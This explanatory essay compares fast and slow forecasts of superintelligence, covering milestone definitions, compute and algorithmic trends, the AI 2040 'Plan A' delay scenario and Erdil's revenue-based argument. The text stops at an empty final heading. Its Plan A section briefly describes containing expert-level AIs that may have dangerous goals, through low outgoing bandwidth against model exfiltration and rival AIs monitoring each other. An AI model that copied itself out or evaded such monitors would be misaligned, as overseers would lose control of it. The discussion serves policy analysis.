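# Fast and slow timelines to superintelligence, and what drives the gap between them

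## What a superintelligence date refers to

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For decades, researchers have tried to predict when it, or the earlier milestone of human-level AI, will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since 1999. Both reasoned from the computing power of the human brain, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts and scenarios of advanced AI.

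Current forecasts of superintelligence range from 2027 to the 2040s and later. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about the technology. The rest arises because forecasters date different events or report different features of the same forecast, and a reader has to adjust for these differences before comparing two dates.

### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project divides progress toward superintelligence into milestones, four of which are enough for most comparisons. The earliest is the Automated Coder (AC), defined as AI that a leading AI company would keep over all its human software engineers if it could not have both. Engineers could still have jobs when AC arrives, because a company may well get more done with both than with either alone. In the group's forecasting model, the AI has to match the human staff while running on 5% of the company's computing power.

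Besides writing code, AI researchers have to choose which experiments to run and work out what to conclude from them, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has this skill as well as coding ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

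AC and SAR concern work inside an AI company. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, the AI Futures Project asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

ASI is a still higher bar. The group requires the gap between ASI and the best human to be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If the best lawyer is 4 standard deviations above the median lawyer, ASI would have to be 8 above the best lawyer, or 12 above the median. This seems hard to measure directly, and the group describes its own step from research ability to general ability as very rough. Its ASI dates therefore deserve less trust than its AC dates, even setting aside disagreements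 about AI.

Two people can expect the same events and still give different dates for superintelligence. Suppose both expect AC in 2028, SAR in 2029, TED-AI in 2030 and ASI in 2034 (the years are invented). If one uses "superintelligence" to mean SAR and the other uses it to mean ASI, the first will answer 2029 and the second 2034. A journalist might report this as a five-year disagreement about the future, although they differ only in how they use the word.

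Both people may be using the word correctly, because published definitions differ. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) applies "superintelligence" to AI that can fully automate AI research (SAR) or do all digital tasks (TED-AI). *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, sets a far higher bar than even the AI Futures Project does. It defines ASI as AI that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while working perhaps ten times faster. Someone who shared the forecast above but used this definition would probably name a year later than 2034.

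The older term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is even more ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues use it for the level of the median human, while other writers reserve it for AI that matches top experts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to interpret as a considered view about technology. More likely, the respondents had no settled forecast and their answers depended on how the question was worded.

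Some dates refer to an event rather than a capability. Mowshowitz points out that people also give timelines to a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, or to a visible takeover by AI. Such dates end up in comparisons of AGI forecasts. For example, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) includes in its history of Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI medians a 2020 remark that was about the point of no return.

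### Timeline, takeoff and economic effect

A timeline is a forecast of when a named milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence. It is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and published forecasts range from a few months to many years. The starting point varies, even within the AI Futures Project's work, which sometimes counts from the automated coder (AC) milestone and sometimes from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone.

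A date for ASI depends on both when AC arrives and how long takeoff lasts, so forecasters with very different views can give the same date. One may expect AC in 2027 and then seven years of gradual progress to superintelligence. Another may expect AC in 2033 and superintelligence twelve months later. Both would name 2034, but only the first expects years of warning.

Takeoff speed and timelines may depend on each other, so adding a standard takeoff to every timeline may not work. In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival of AC tends to go with fast takeoff, because some of the same assumptions produce both. Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, is unsure that this is right. If AC comes late, companies will by then have accumulated vast amounts of computing power, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

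A system's capability is also distinct from its effect on the economy. The TED-AI test concerns what a system could do, so a system could pass it before any employer had bought it. Informed people can expect large advances in AI without expecting much faster economic growth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, conducted with academic partners between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 leading economists, along with AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where even "moderate" meant AI that completes five-day coding tasks and runs semi-autonomous laboratories. Yet they expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, not far above ordinary projections. Their median forecast was still only 3.5% if progress was rapid,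 with AI that runs companies as well as a competent chief executive.

The economists mostly cited delays. Electrification and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity, and power plants and data centres take years to build. Even if the economists underrate what such AI would do, someone can forecast normal growth in 2035 without forecasting weak AI that year.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, reject a clean separation between capability and its effects. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with contributors to the scenario *AI 2027*, they treat AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. In their view, no laboratory can produce AGI by scaling up models in isolation, because it needs a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace. If they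 are right, slow adoption delays the capability as well as its effects.

### Compute, algorithms and automated research

Every forecast of these milestones makes assumptions, stated or not, about three inputs. The first is compute, or computing power, which includes training compute, used to build models, and experiment compute, used to test research ideas. The second is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The name is slightly misleading, since better training data may account for much of this fall. The third is the automation of AI research, meaning the share of the work of improving AI that AI systems do themselves.

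Forecasters combine compute and algorithmic progress into one quantity, effective compute. Suppose a company trains a new model with 4 times the compute it used for the previous one, and better methods have made training 3 times as efficient. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and 12 times the previous model's compute, so effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. These figures are close to real annual rates. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and they cite estimates that training efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year.

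One simple kind of forecast calculates how long effective compute will take to grow from the level of today's best models to the level a milestone requires, given its yearly growth rate. The table shows the results for two hypothetical gaps between those levels. Its middle row assumes that spending on hardware stops growing, so compute rises only as chips improve, by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

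| Yearly growth assumed | Effective compute | Years to a 10,000-fold increase | Years to a 100-million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ×4, efficiency ×3 | ×12 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Compute ×1.5, efficiency ×3 | ×4.5 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Compute ×4, efficiency ×9 | ×36 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

The bottom row represents automation. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a company would get two years of efficiency gains in one, so a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold (3 × 3 = 9). Better AI would presumably also do better research, which would raise the pace further. Genewein and colleagues identify this loop as the factor that could make growth faster than exponential, but they note that frictions in finite systems usually end such growth early. Whether the loop accelerates or fades affects a projected date far more than small differences in the starting rates.

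Effective compute is an imperfect measure. Efficiency gains are measured by performance on a particular test, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, and a different test can yield a different gain. Multiplying compute by efficiency is also accurate only if a better method helps small and large training runs equally. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* presents evidence that some important methods help large runs much more. If so, growth in compute and growth in efficiency are not independent, and a slowdown in compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

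### A date as a summary of a distribution

A careful forecast spreads 100% of probability across the years in which a milestone might arrive and the possibility that it never does. For example, a forecaster might give SAR an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and spread the remaining 48% thinly over later years and "never".

The mode of this distribution is its most likely single year, 2027, which has an 18% chance of being the year the milestone arrives. The median is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative probability is 43% at the end of 2029 and 52% at the end of 2030, so the median falls late in 2030. Both dates describe the same forecast. Headlines that compare one person's mode with another's median have caused much confusion about whether forecasters changed their minds.

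The median is the 50th percentile. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival, and the 90th is the date by which the chance is 90%. The range between them is an 80% interval, which is often very lopsided for AI milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Eli Lifland's August 2026 percentiles for AC as June 2027 (10th), January 2030 (median) and October 2070 (90th). Lifland has since moved towards earlier dates, but the lopsided shape is typical. A milestone can arrive only a few years earlier than expected, because it hasn't happened yet, but it can arrive decades later. This long tail is also why forecasters quote medians and seldom averages, since any probability of "never" makes the average date infinite.

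A forecast can also be conditional, meaning it holds only if a stated assumption does. The economists' 3.5% growth figure was conditional on rapid AI progress, which they gave only a 14% chance. For timelines, the most important condition is "no deliberate slowdown", meaning that neither companies nor governments impose a delay. A forecast with this condition must still allow for other delays, such as shortages of chips or electricity.

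Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody intervenes, and a 30% chance that governments agree on a pause that delays SAR past 2028. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Only the 60% is a view about the technology alone. Forecasters have not always been clear about which kind of probability they meant. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that its documents had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its authors were assuming there would be none. Since then, its forecasts have been conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Without that condition, a date such as 2040 may mean that the forecaster expects progress to be slow or that they plan to slow it down.

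Comparing forecasts that share a milestone, statistic and condition removes a good part of the apparent disagreement, but not all of it. In their joint Asterisk statement, the *AI 2027* team and their critics found that they expected much the same from the following few years, including AI that outscores human experts on most existing tests. But the *AI 2027* team thought AI that could do virtually everything top humans can would more likely than not arrive within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. A late date does not always imply pessimism about test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cites Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, whose multi-decade timelines differ from Lifland's shorter ones largely because Erdil puts less trust in benchmarks as a measure of progress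 towards human-level AI. People who have carefully studied much the same evidence therefore still differ by more than a decade, and the question is which of their assumptions about compute, algorithms and automated research explain the gap.

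## Why the AI 2040 scenario puts superintelligence in 2040

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because governments delay it. The scenario, subtitled *Plan A*, describes year by year how the United States and China could agree to develop AI more slowly than their companies otherwise would. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until the world is ready. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, who published the scenario on 9 July 2026, call it "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They think companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years.

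AI Futures Project explained in its launch post that, in the same story, superintelligence would have come in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The scenario's own timeline puts an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research, in 2030. Both can happen that year only if takeoff lasts less than a year. In a branch where companies race without restraint, superintelligence comes in 2031, so the governments' policy delays it by nine or ten years. AI Futures Project chose 2030 because a concrete story needs a concrete timeline. Kokotajlo's own median for the automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), whose published interview with him was recorded in July.

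AI 2040 also sketches four other ways the United States could respond, which show how much the date depends on policy. Mowshowitz summarises them in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Under Plan B, America sabotages rival projects to gain time. Under Plan C, the leading developers use their lead to proceed more cautiously, and under Plan D they race. Plan S is a complete shutdown, which some supporters hope would gain more than 25 years, according to the discussion under AI Futures Project's launch post. All five plans start from the same assumptions about technology, yet superintelligence could arrive in 2031 under one and after 2050 under another.

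### A deliberate delay and a slow trend

Other forecasters reach dates near 2040 without assuming that anyone intervenes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) shows how slower compute growth can produce such a forecast. It models AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, measured in human working time. In the model, growth in time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth. Suppose that a milestone would arrive in seven years, in 2033, at the present growth rate. If investors lost patience and compute growth halved immediately, the milestone would take fourteen years and arrive in 2040.

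That model assumes that better software alone will not drive a takeoff. If automated researchers can keep improving AI without more hardware, a compute slowdown would delay superintelligence by less than the model implies.

The two kinds of forecast differ greatly on the years before 2040. In *AI 2040*, AI matches top human experts by the mid-2030s and most Americans have stopped working. A slow-trend forecaster would expect AI in 2035 to be well short of that. Different news should also change each forecast. A collapse in chip investment would support the slow trend, whereas a failed summit between Washington and Beijing would move the expected date in *AI 2040* closer to 2030. Averaging the two dates, or counting both as evidence of slow progress, would mix a forecast with a policy target.

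### From the 2029 deal to 2040

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China could plausibly agree because its leaders would share American fears about losing control of AI. They would also be behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

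In the early 2030s the two governments let companies keep advancing AI, but only in monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. This phase is easy to miss in short accounts of the plan. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, an economist dismissed the plan as another call for a pause, and Larsen answered that it recommends scaling quickly to the level of top human experts and pausing only then.

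The pause begins in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches roughly the level of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). AI 2040 argues that people could still contain systems at this level, even if the systems had dangerous goals. Data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries would watch every action and refer anything suspicious to people. These measures would fail against a superintelligence, so governments wait while very large numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that people can trust.

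By 2040 the governments are confident enough to give AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary policy. Takeoff follows soon afterwards, which Alexander says is "just for narrative flow". He says that if the trusted AIs asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. Kokotajlo likewise told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. AI 2040 therefore recommends a sequence of conditions, and the date is its authors' guess at when a well-run effort might meet them.

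| Period | Limit on AI capability | Economy in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 2029–2030 | Governments agree the deal and prevent the automation of AI research | Still recognisable |
| Early 2030s | A ceiling that both countries raise together | Growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33 |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Fixed near the level of top human experts | Governments cap growth at one doubling a year |
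| 2040 | Governments hand over some final decisions, and takeoff follows | Superintelligence |

The limits on capability and on quantity are separate. During the pause AIs get no smarter, but their population grows two- to fourfold a year. Countries enforce the cap on economic growth with a cap-and-trade system for compute, limiting the total and trading shares of it. To show why they would want one, Alexander supposes that America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. In ten years the American economy would expand ninefold relative to China's, and the weaker country would have good reason to abandon the deal.

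### What holds the date back

The plan depends first on knowing where the chips are. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can order those firms to sell to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records lead to many of the rest. According to Alexander, AI 2040 estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would then move the chips to licensed sites where the other country's auditors could see how they were being used. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

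Limiting chips alone would not delay superintelligence until 2040, because algorithms also improve. If training compute stayed fixed while efficiency rose threefold a year, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold in a little over eight years and about 59,000-fold in ten. These are upper estimates, since restricting compute would probably slow research on algorithms too. The plan therefore limits capability directly. Regulators also try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most of the permitted improvement comes from larger training runs. They do this because a government can count data centres and destroy them if necessary, but cannot take back an algorithm that other people have learned.

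Companies must also publish their research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that openness would make unsafe practices easier to spot and let other companies and countries catch up. It should also weaken the incentive to race, since a company gains less from a discovery its rivals can read about. Customers' conversations would stay private.

A proposal for a shorter delay gives an idea of how much restraint a ten-year delay requires. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid advance once AI does its own research, by one year. They would use that year to negotiate something like Plan A or Plan S.

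### Why the authors do not ask for longer

AI 2040 ends the delay, even though a longer one might seem safer, mainly because its authors expect the deal to weaken. Alexander points to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades before the two governments let them lapse, and to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. A government that planned to spend fifty years preparing would probably be back in a race before it finished.

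Hidden chips set another limit. AI 2040 calculates that if China concealed the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors cannot find and trained a dangerous AI on them, the project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In the branch of the scenario where this happens, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world total goes to AI research, so the secret project has roughly 1/200 of the open effort's compute. It reaches superintelligence around 2044.

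Chips and algorithms also get cheaper to use each year. Once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, inspectors could not find every machine capable of training one. Alexander adds a point that the main text omits, which is that while the world waits, it remains exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent.

Some sympathetic readers prefer different limits. One proposed, in the discussion under AI Futures Project's post, destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that if the deal broke down, rebuilding would still take 10–20 years before anyone could train a leading model. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner much more power in a world with few others. A contributor to the scenario would rather restrict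 the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve, and thinks this could add 15–30 years in many cases. These people mostly agree about how soon superintelligence could come, but disagree about how long governments can keep a promise and which inputs they can control.

### How fast the "slow" world moves

Kokotajlo expects that even if AI were frozen at today's level, it would change society over twenty years about as much as the internet did. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy in Plan A grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33 and then roughly doubles each year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, compared with 62% in the scenario's 2027. According to a footnote quoted under AI Futures Project's launch post, world output rises about 200-fold over the 2030s. That averages about 70% a year. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected American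 growth of only 3.5%, even with rapid AI progress.

People live on a "citizen's dividend", a payment to everyone that Alexander says starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. This 64-fold rise is a poor guide to how fast production grows. An economy that doubles annually grows only fourfold in two years, so most of the increase would have to come from the price adjustment or from paying out a larger share of output.

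Mowshowitz considers the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much weaker growth. This seems right for the date. AI 2040 justifies the delay by the difficulty of alignment and the danger of concentrated power, and neither depends on whether output grows by 85% a year or by 10%. Slower growth would, however, make the dividend smaller and might reduce public support for the deal.

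### Which parts are predictions

The authors recommend that governments adopt the policies, but they do not expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance. The authors do predict what would follow adoption, including the growth, the job losses and the behaviour of other countries. They chose to have America make only good choices in the story, but everyone else acts as the authors think they really would, including China, which tries to cheat when it has reason to.

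The 8% employment figure therefore applies only if governments adopt the plan and carry it out reasonably well. Even then, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The 2040 date is also not the authors' median for superintelligence, since they see at least an 80% chance that no such deal happens.

Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped critique drafts, calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and complains that readers cannot tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. For example, Ngo would prefer a slower final handover, and according to Mowshowitz, so would the authors. Ngo also recommended removing the dates because people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replies that such a story needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. Larsen has pointed to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.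 The day after publication, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the future of AI and the best strategy.

### Objections to the date

**The deal may fail.** Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but notes that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the parties signed them. The restrictions governments imposed during Covid were also unthinkable a few months earlier.

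Even after the two governments sign the deal, the date of superintelligence would depend on when they agree to raise the ceiling, because that affects the pace of the early 2030s. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes monitoring and deterrence at length but has no procedures for making decisions. If the governments cannot agree, the ceiling might stay where it is for years, or one side might leave the deal.

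If the deal collapsed, takeoff could also be faster than it would have been in 2030. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the world would by then have ten or a hundred times more compute. AI 2040 proposes making progress reversible by having the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it breaks down. This mutual vulnerability should also discourage either side from leaving. But destroying data centres would not erase the research that companies had published in the meantime, so a new race would probably start from a more advanced position than the old one.

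**A more efficient algorithm might get around the limits on compute.** Someone could discover how to train superhuman AI on modest hardware, and if research were open, everyone would soon know how. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post therefore favored restricting publication, noting that the design behind today's language models spread because Google published it. An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, each could run it without the other knowing.

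The authors also doubt that such a discovery is likely. One of them argued in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes supporting research, which attributes most of the measured progress in the early stage of language-model training to a handful of methods whose benefit depends on scale. Such a method might double efficiency in a tiny training run but multiply it a thousandfold in a huge one, so a secret project with few chips would gain little from reading about it.

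This is fairly good evidence about small projects in the next few years, but weaker evidence about the late 2030s. The author who cited the low rate of past breakthroughs added that an argument that research effort would be much greater under Plan A would be more worrying. The scenario seems to provide one, since it contains vast numbers of expert-level AIs. Regulators would have to keep these AIs from advancing algorithms, either directly or as a by-product of other research. One critic in the discussion thinks the resulting bureaucracy could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two. If so, governments would have to rely almost entirely on the capability ceiling and recognise when a cheaper model had crossed it.

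**Takeoff may not be sharp.** Ngo doubts that AI's progress on tests will carry over to the wider world as quickly as the scenario assumes. Ramez Naam argues that returns to AI research diminish too steeply for software alone to produce an intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz replies that credible models allow one, and that the scenario's takeoff also relies on growing hardware. How much Plan A achieves depends on who is right. If superintelligence would have come in 2038 anyway, the plan would delay it by two years instead of ten, and governments would still bear the cost of inspecting every large data centre. Mowshowitz accepts this, and says that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

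Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right and suggests agreeing in advance on triggers for a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept this, since sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and worried people expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction. The triggers might also come too late. If AI companies automate their own research before other jobs, as Kokotajlo fears, unemployment could still be low when takeoff begins.

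## Fast and slow forecasts side by side

Forecasts that involve no treaty or pause still differ by decades, now partly because forecasters last revised their dates at different times. On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, largely because of its own AI. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier. The surveys and expert panels described below collected their answers before the report came out.

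### Forecasts for 2027 to 2030

The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody imposes a substantial slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at only 50%. The new dates are based on METR's estimate and on several extrapolations of research automation, most of which put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

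Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is less likely than not, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people have started to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. His forecast and the AI Futures Project's fall on opposite sides of 50%, but they may be only ten or twenty percentage points apart.

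The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. "By 2030" is an outer limit, so his median may be earlier. He calls this level of AI superintelligence, but it is close to the definition of TED-AI. He reasons mainly from mathematics, where AI went from failing school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. He argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best, because companies mostly want to know whether a change makes models better and can find out by experiment. Patel kept to his date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), though he repeated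 that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). "Superhuman AI" could mean anything from SAR upwards, so the three-year move is more informative than the date. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, defines his milestone as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that it will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

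Some people who wrote about AI research this autumn don't accept these dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts in every field, and METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years, but doubts that this will make them dramatically different in nature. These objections don't amount to a forecast for the 2040s, since a person who rejects 2027 might have a median forecast of 2029 or 2060.

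### Erdil's case for about twenty years

Ege Erdil made the most detailed economic argument for a late date in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. His milestone was the full automation of remote work, meaning every job people can do from home. His median forecast was about 20 years away, roughly 2045, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue, particularly that of the chip designer Nvidia, which publishes quarterly accounts and sells to most of the companies that build or run AI. As for the alternatives, no benchmark measures the ability to take over a job, and extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would give a timeline of a century or more.

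Next Erdil estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, so pay for those jobs comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. America is about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide total would be about $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs.

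Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion requires a 200-fold increase, or between seven and eight doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes until the early 2030s, which is the date Erdil got from a simple extrapolation. He starts from that date, and his later one depends on how he expects the growth rate to change.

Erdil expected Nvidia's growth rate to fall. Its annualised revenue had been rising by a steady $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, so its percentage growth was already declining. If it kept adding only that much, it would need about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. He cited the precedent of internet companies, whose combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. He chose an intermediate assumption, that the growth rate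 falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes one year, the second then takes 1.4 years and the seventh 8.5, and all seven take 26 years. Erdil acknowledged that the exact rate of slowdown affects the date, but argued that any reasonable rate would still give a timeline of decades.

The argument also requires that nothing speeds AI up again in the meantime. Most fast forecasts rely on a software-only singularity, in which automated researchers improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates even though the stock of chips barely grows. Erdil gave this about a 10% chance over the following decade. He thought a researcher's job would be nearly as hard to automate as other remote work, and that a shortage of experiments and data would hold automated researchers back. He conceded these arguments were "not very strong". He still expected AI to cause explosive growth eventually,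 as automated industries built more chips and power plants, but only after AI had taken over much of the economy.

The figure of 20 years came from a separate hardware calculation. Erdil assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the human brains it replaced. He estimated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains together. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips had about 1/25,000 of that capacity. As evidence that AI was not yet much more efficient than people, he noted that the industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip, roughly equal to world output per person.

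This second calculation seems weaker than the first. It relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, as Moravec's and Kurzweil's predictions did, and nobody knows how efficiently future software will use a chip. Erdil's own criterion only required AI to match the brains, not exceed them tenfold. If computing power grew steadily over the 20 years, AI would meet that criterion four or five years earlier.

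### What AI revenue has done since

Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue kept at least doubling every year for eight years. So far it has grown much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

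AI revenue also grew faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had already reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September, Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year. The scenario *AI 2027* had projected $38 billion for its largest company that month.

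Revenue of $100 billion is only 0.5% of Erdil's $20 trillion threshold. The table shows when these two companies would reach that threshold at different growth rates, starting from their July 2026 revenue. The last row applies his own rule for how growth slows.

| Growth from July 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| 8-fold a year, as in early 2026 | Early 2029 |
| 4.7-fold a year, as in 2025 | End of 2029 |
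| 3.2-fold a year, as in 2024 | Early 2031 |
| 2-fold a year | Early 2034 |
| 4.7-fold a year at first, with the growth rate falling 30% at each doubling | About 2041 |

Two years of rapid growth have therefore moved the extrapolated dates earlier, but the dates still depend on whether that growth continues. If it does, the extrapolation gives a date around 2030, while Erdil's slowdown still gives one around 2040. The internet companies' revenue doubled for ten years before it slowed, so we can infer little from two good years about how the boom will end. Those years are, however, evidence against the idea that the slowdown had already begun in 2025.

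The comparison is also flawed because Erdil used Nvidia's revenue and Todd uses that of AI developers, which started from a much smaller base and could grow faster for that reason alone. Developers' revenue may be the better measure, since Nvidia's sales, as one reader of the Epoch AI essay objected, measure what companies put into AI and not what they get out of it. Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game, but he doubts that Anthropic can keep growing at its recent pace, because part of its growth came from catching up with OpenAI and there isn't enough computing power to serve so many more customers.

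The $20 trillion threshold is also questionable because it assumes that customers would pay AI companies about as much as they now pay workers. Todd expects competition to hold prices below the value of the work. If he is right, AI could do all remote work while earning far less than $20 trillion, and the revenue method would give dates that are too late. On the other hand, Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or GDP, which is what Erdil would have expected at this stage.

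### Erdil's view in November 2026

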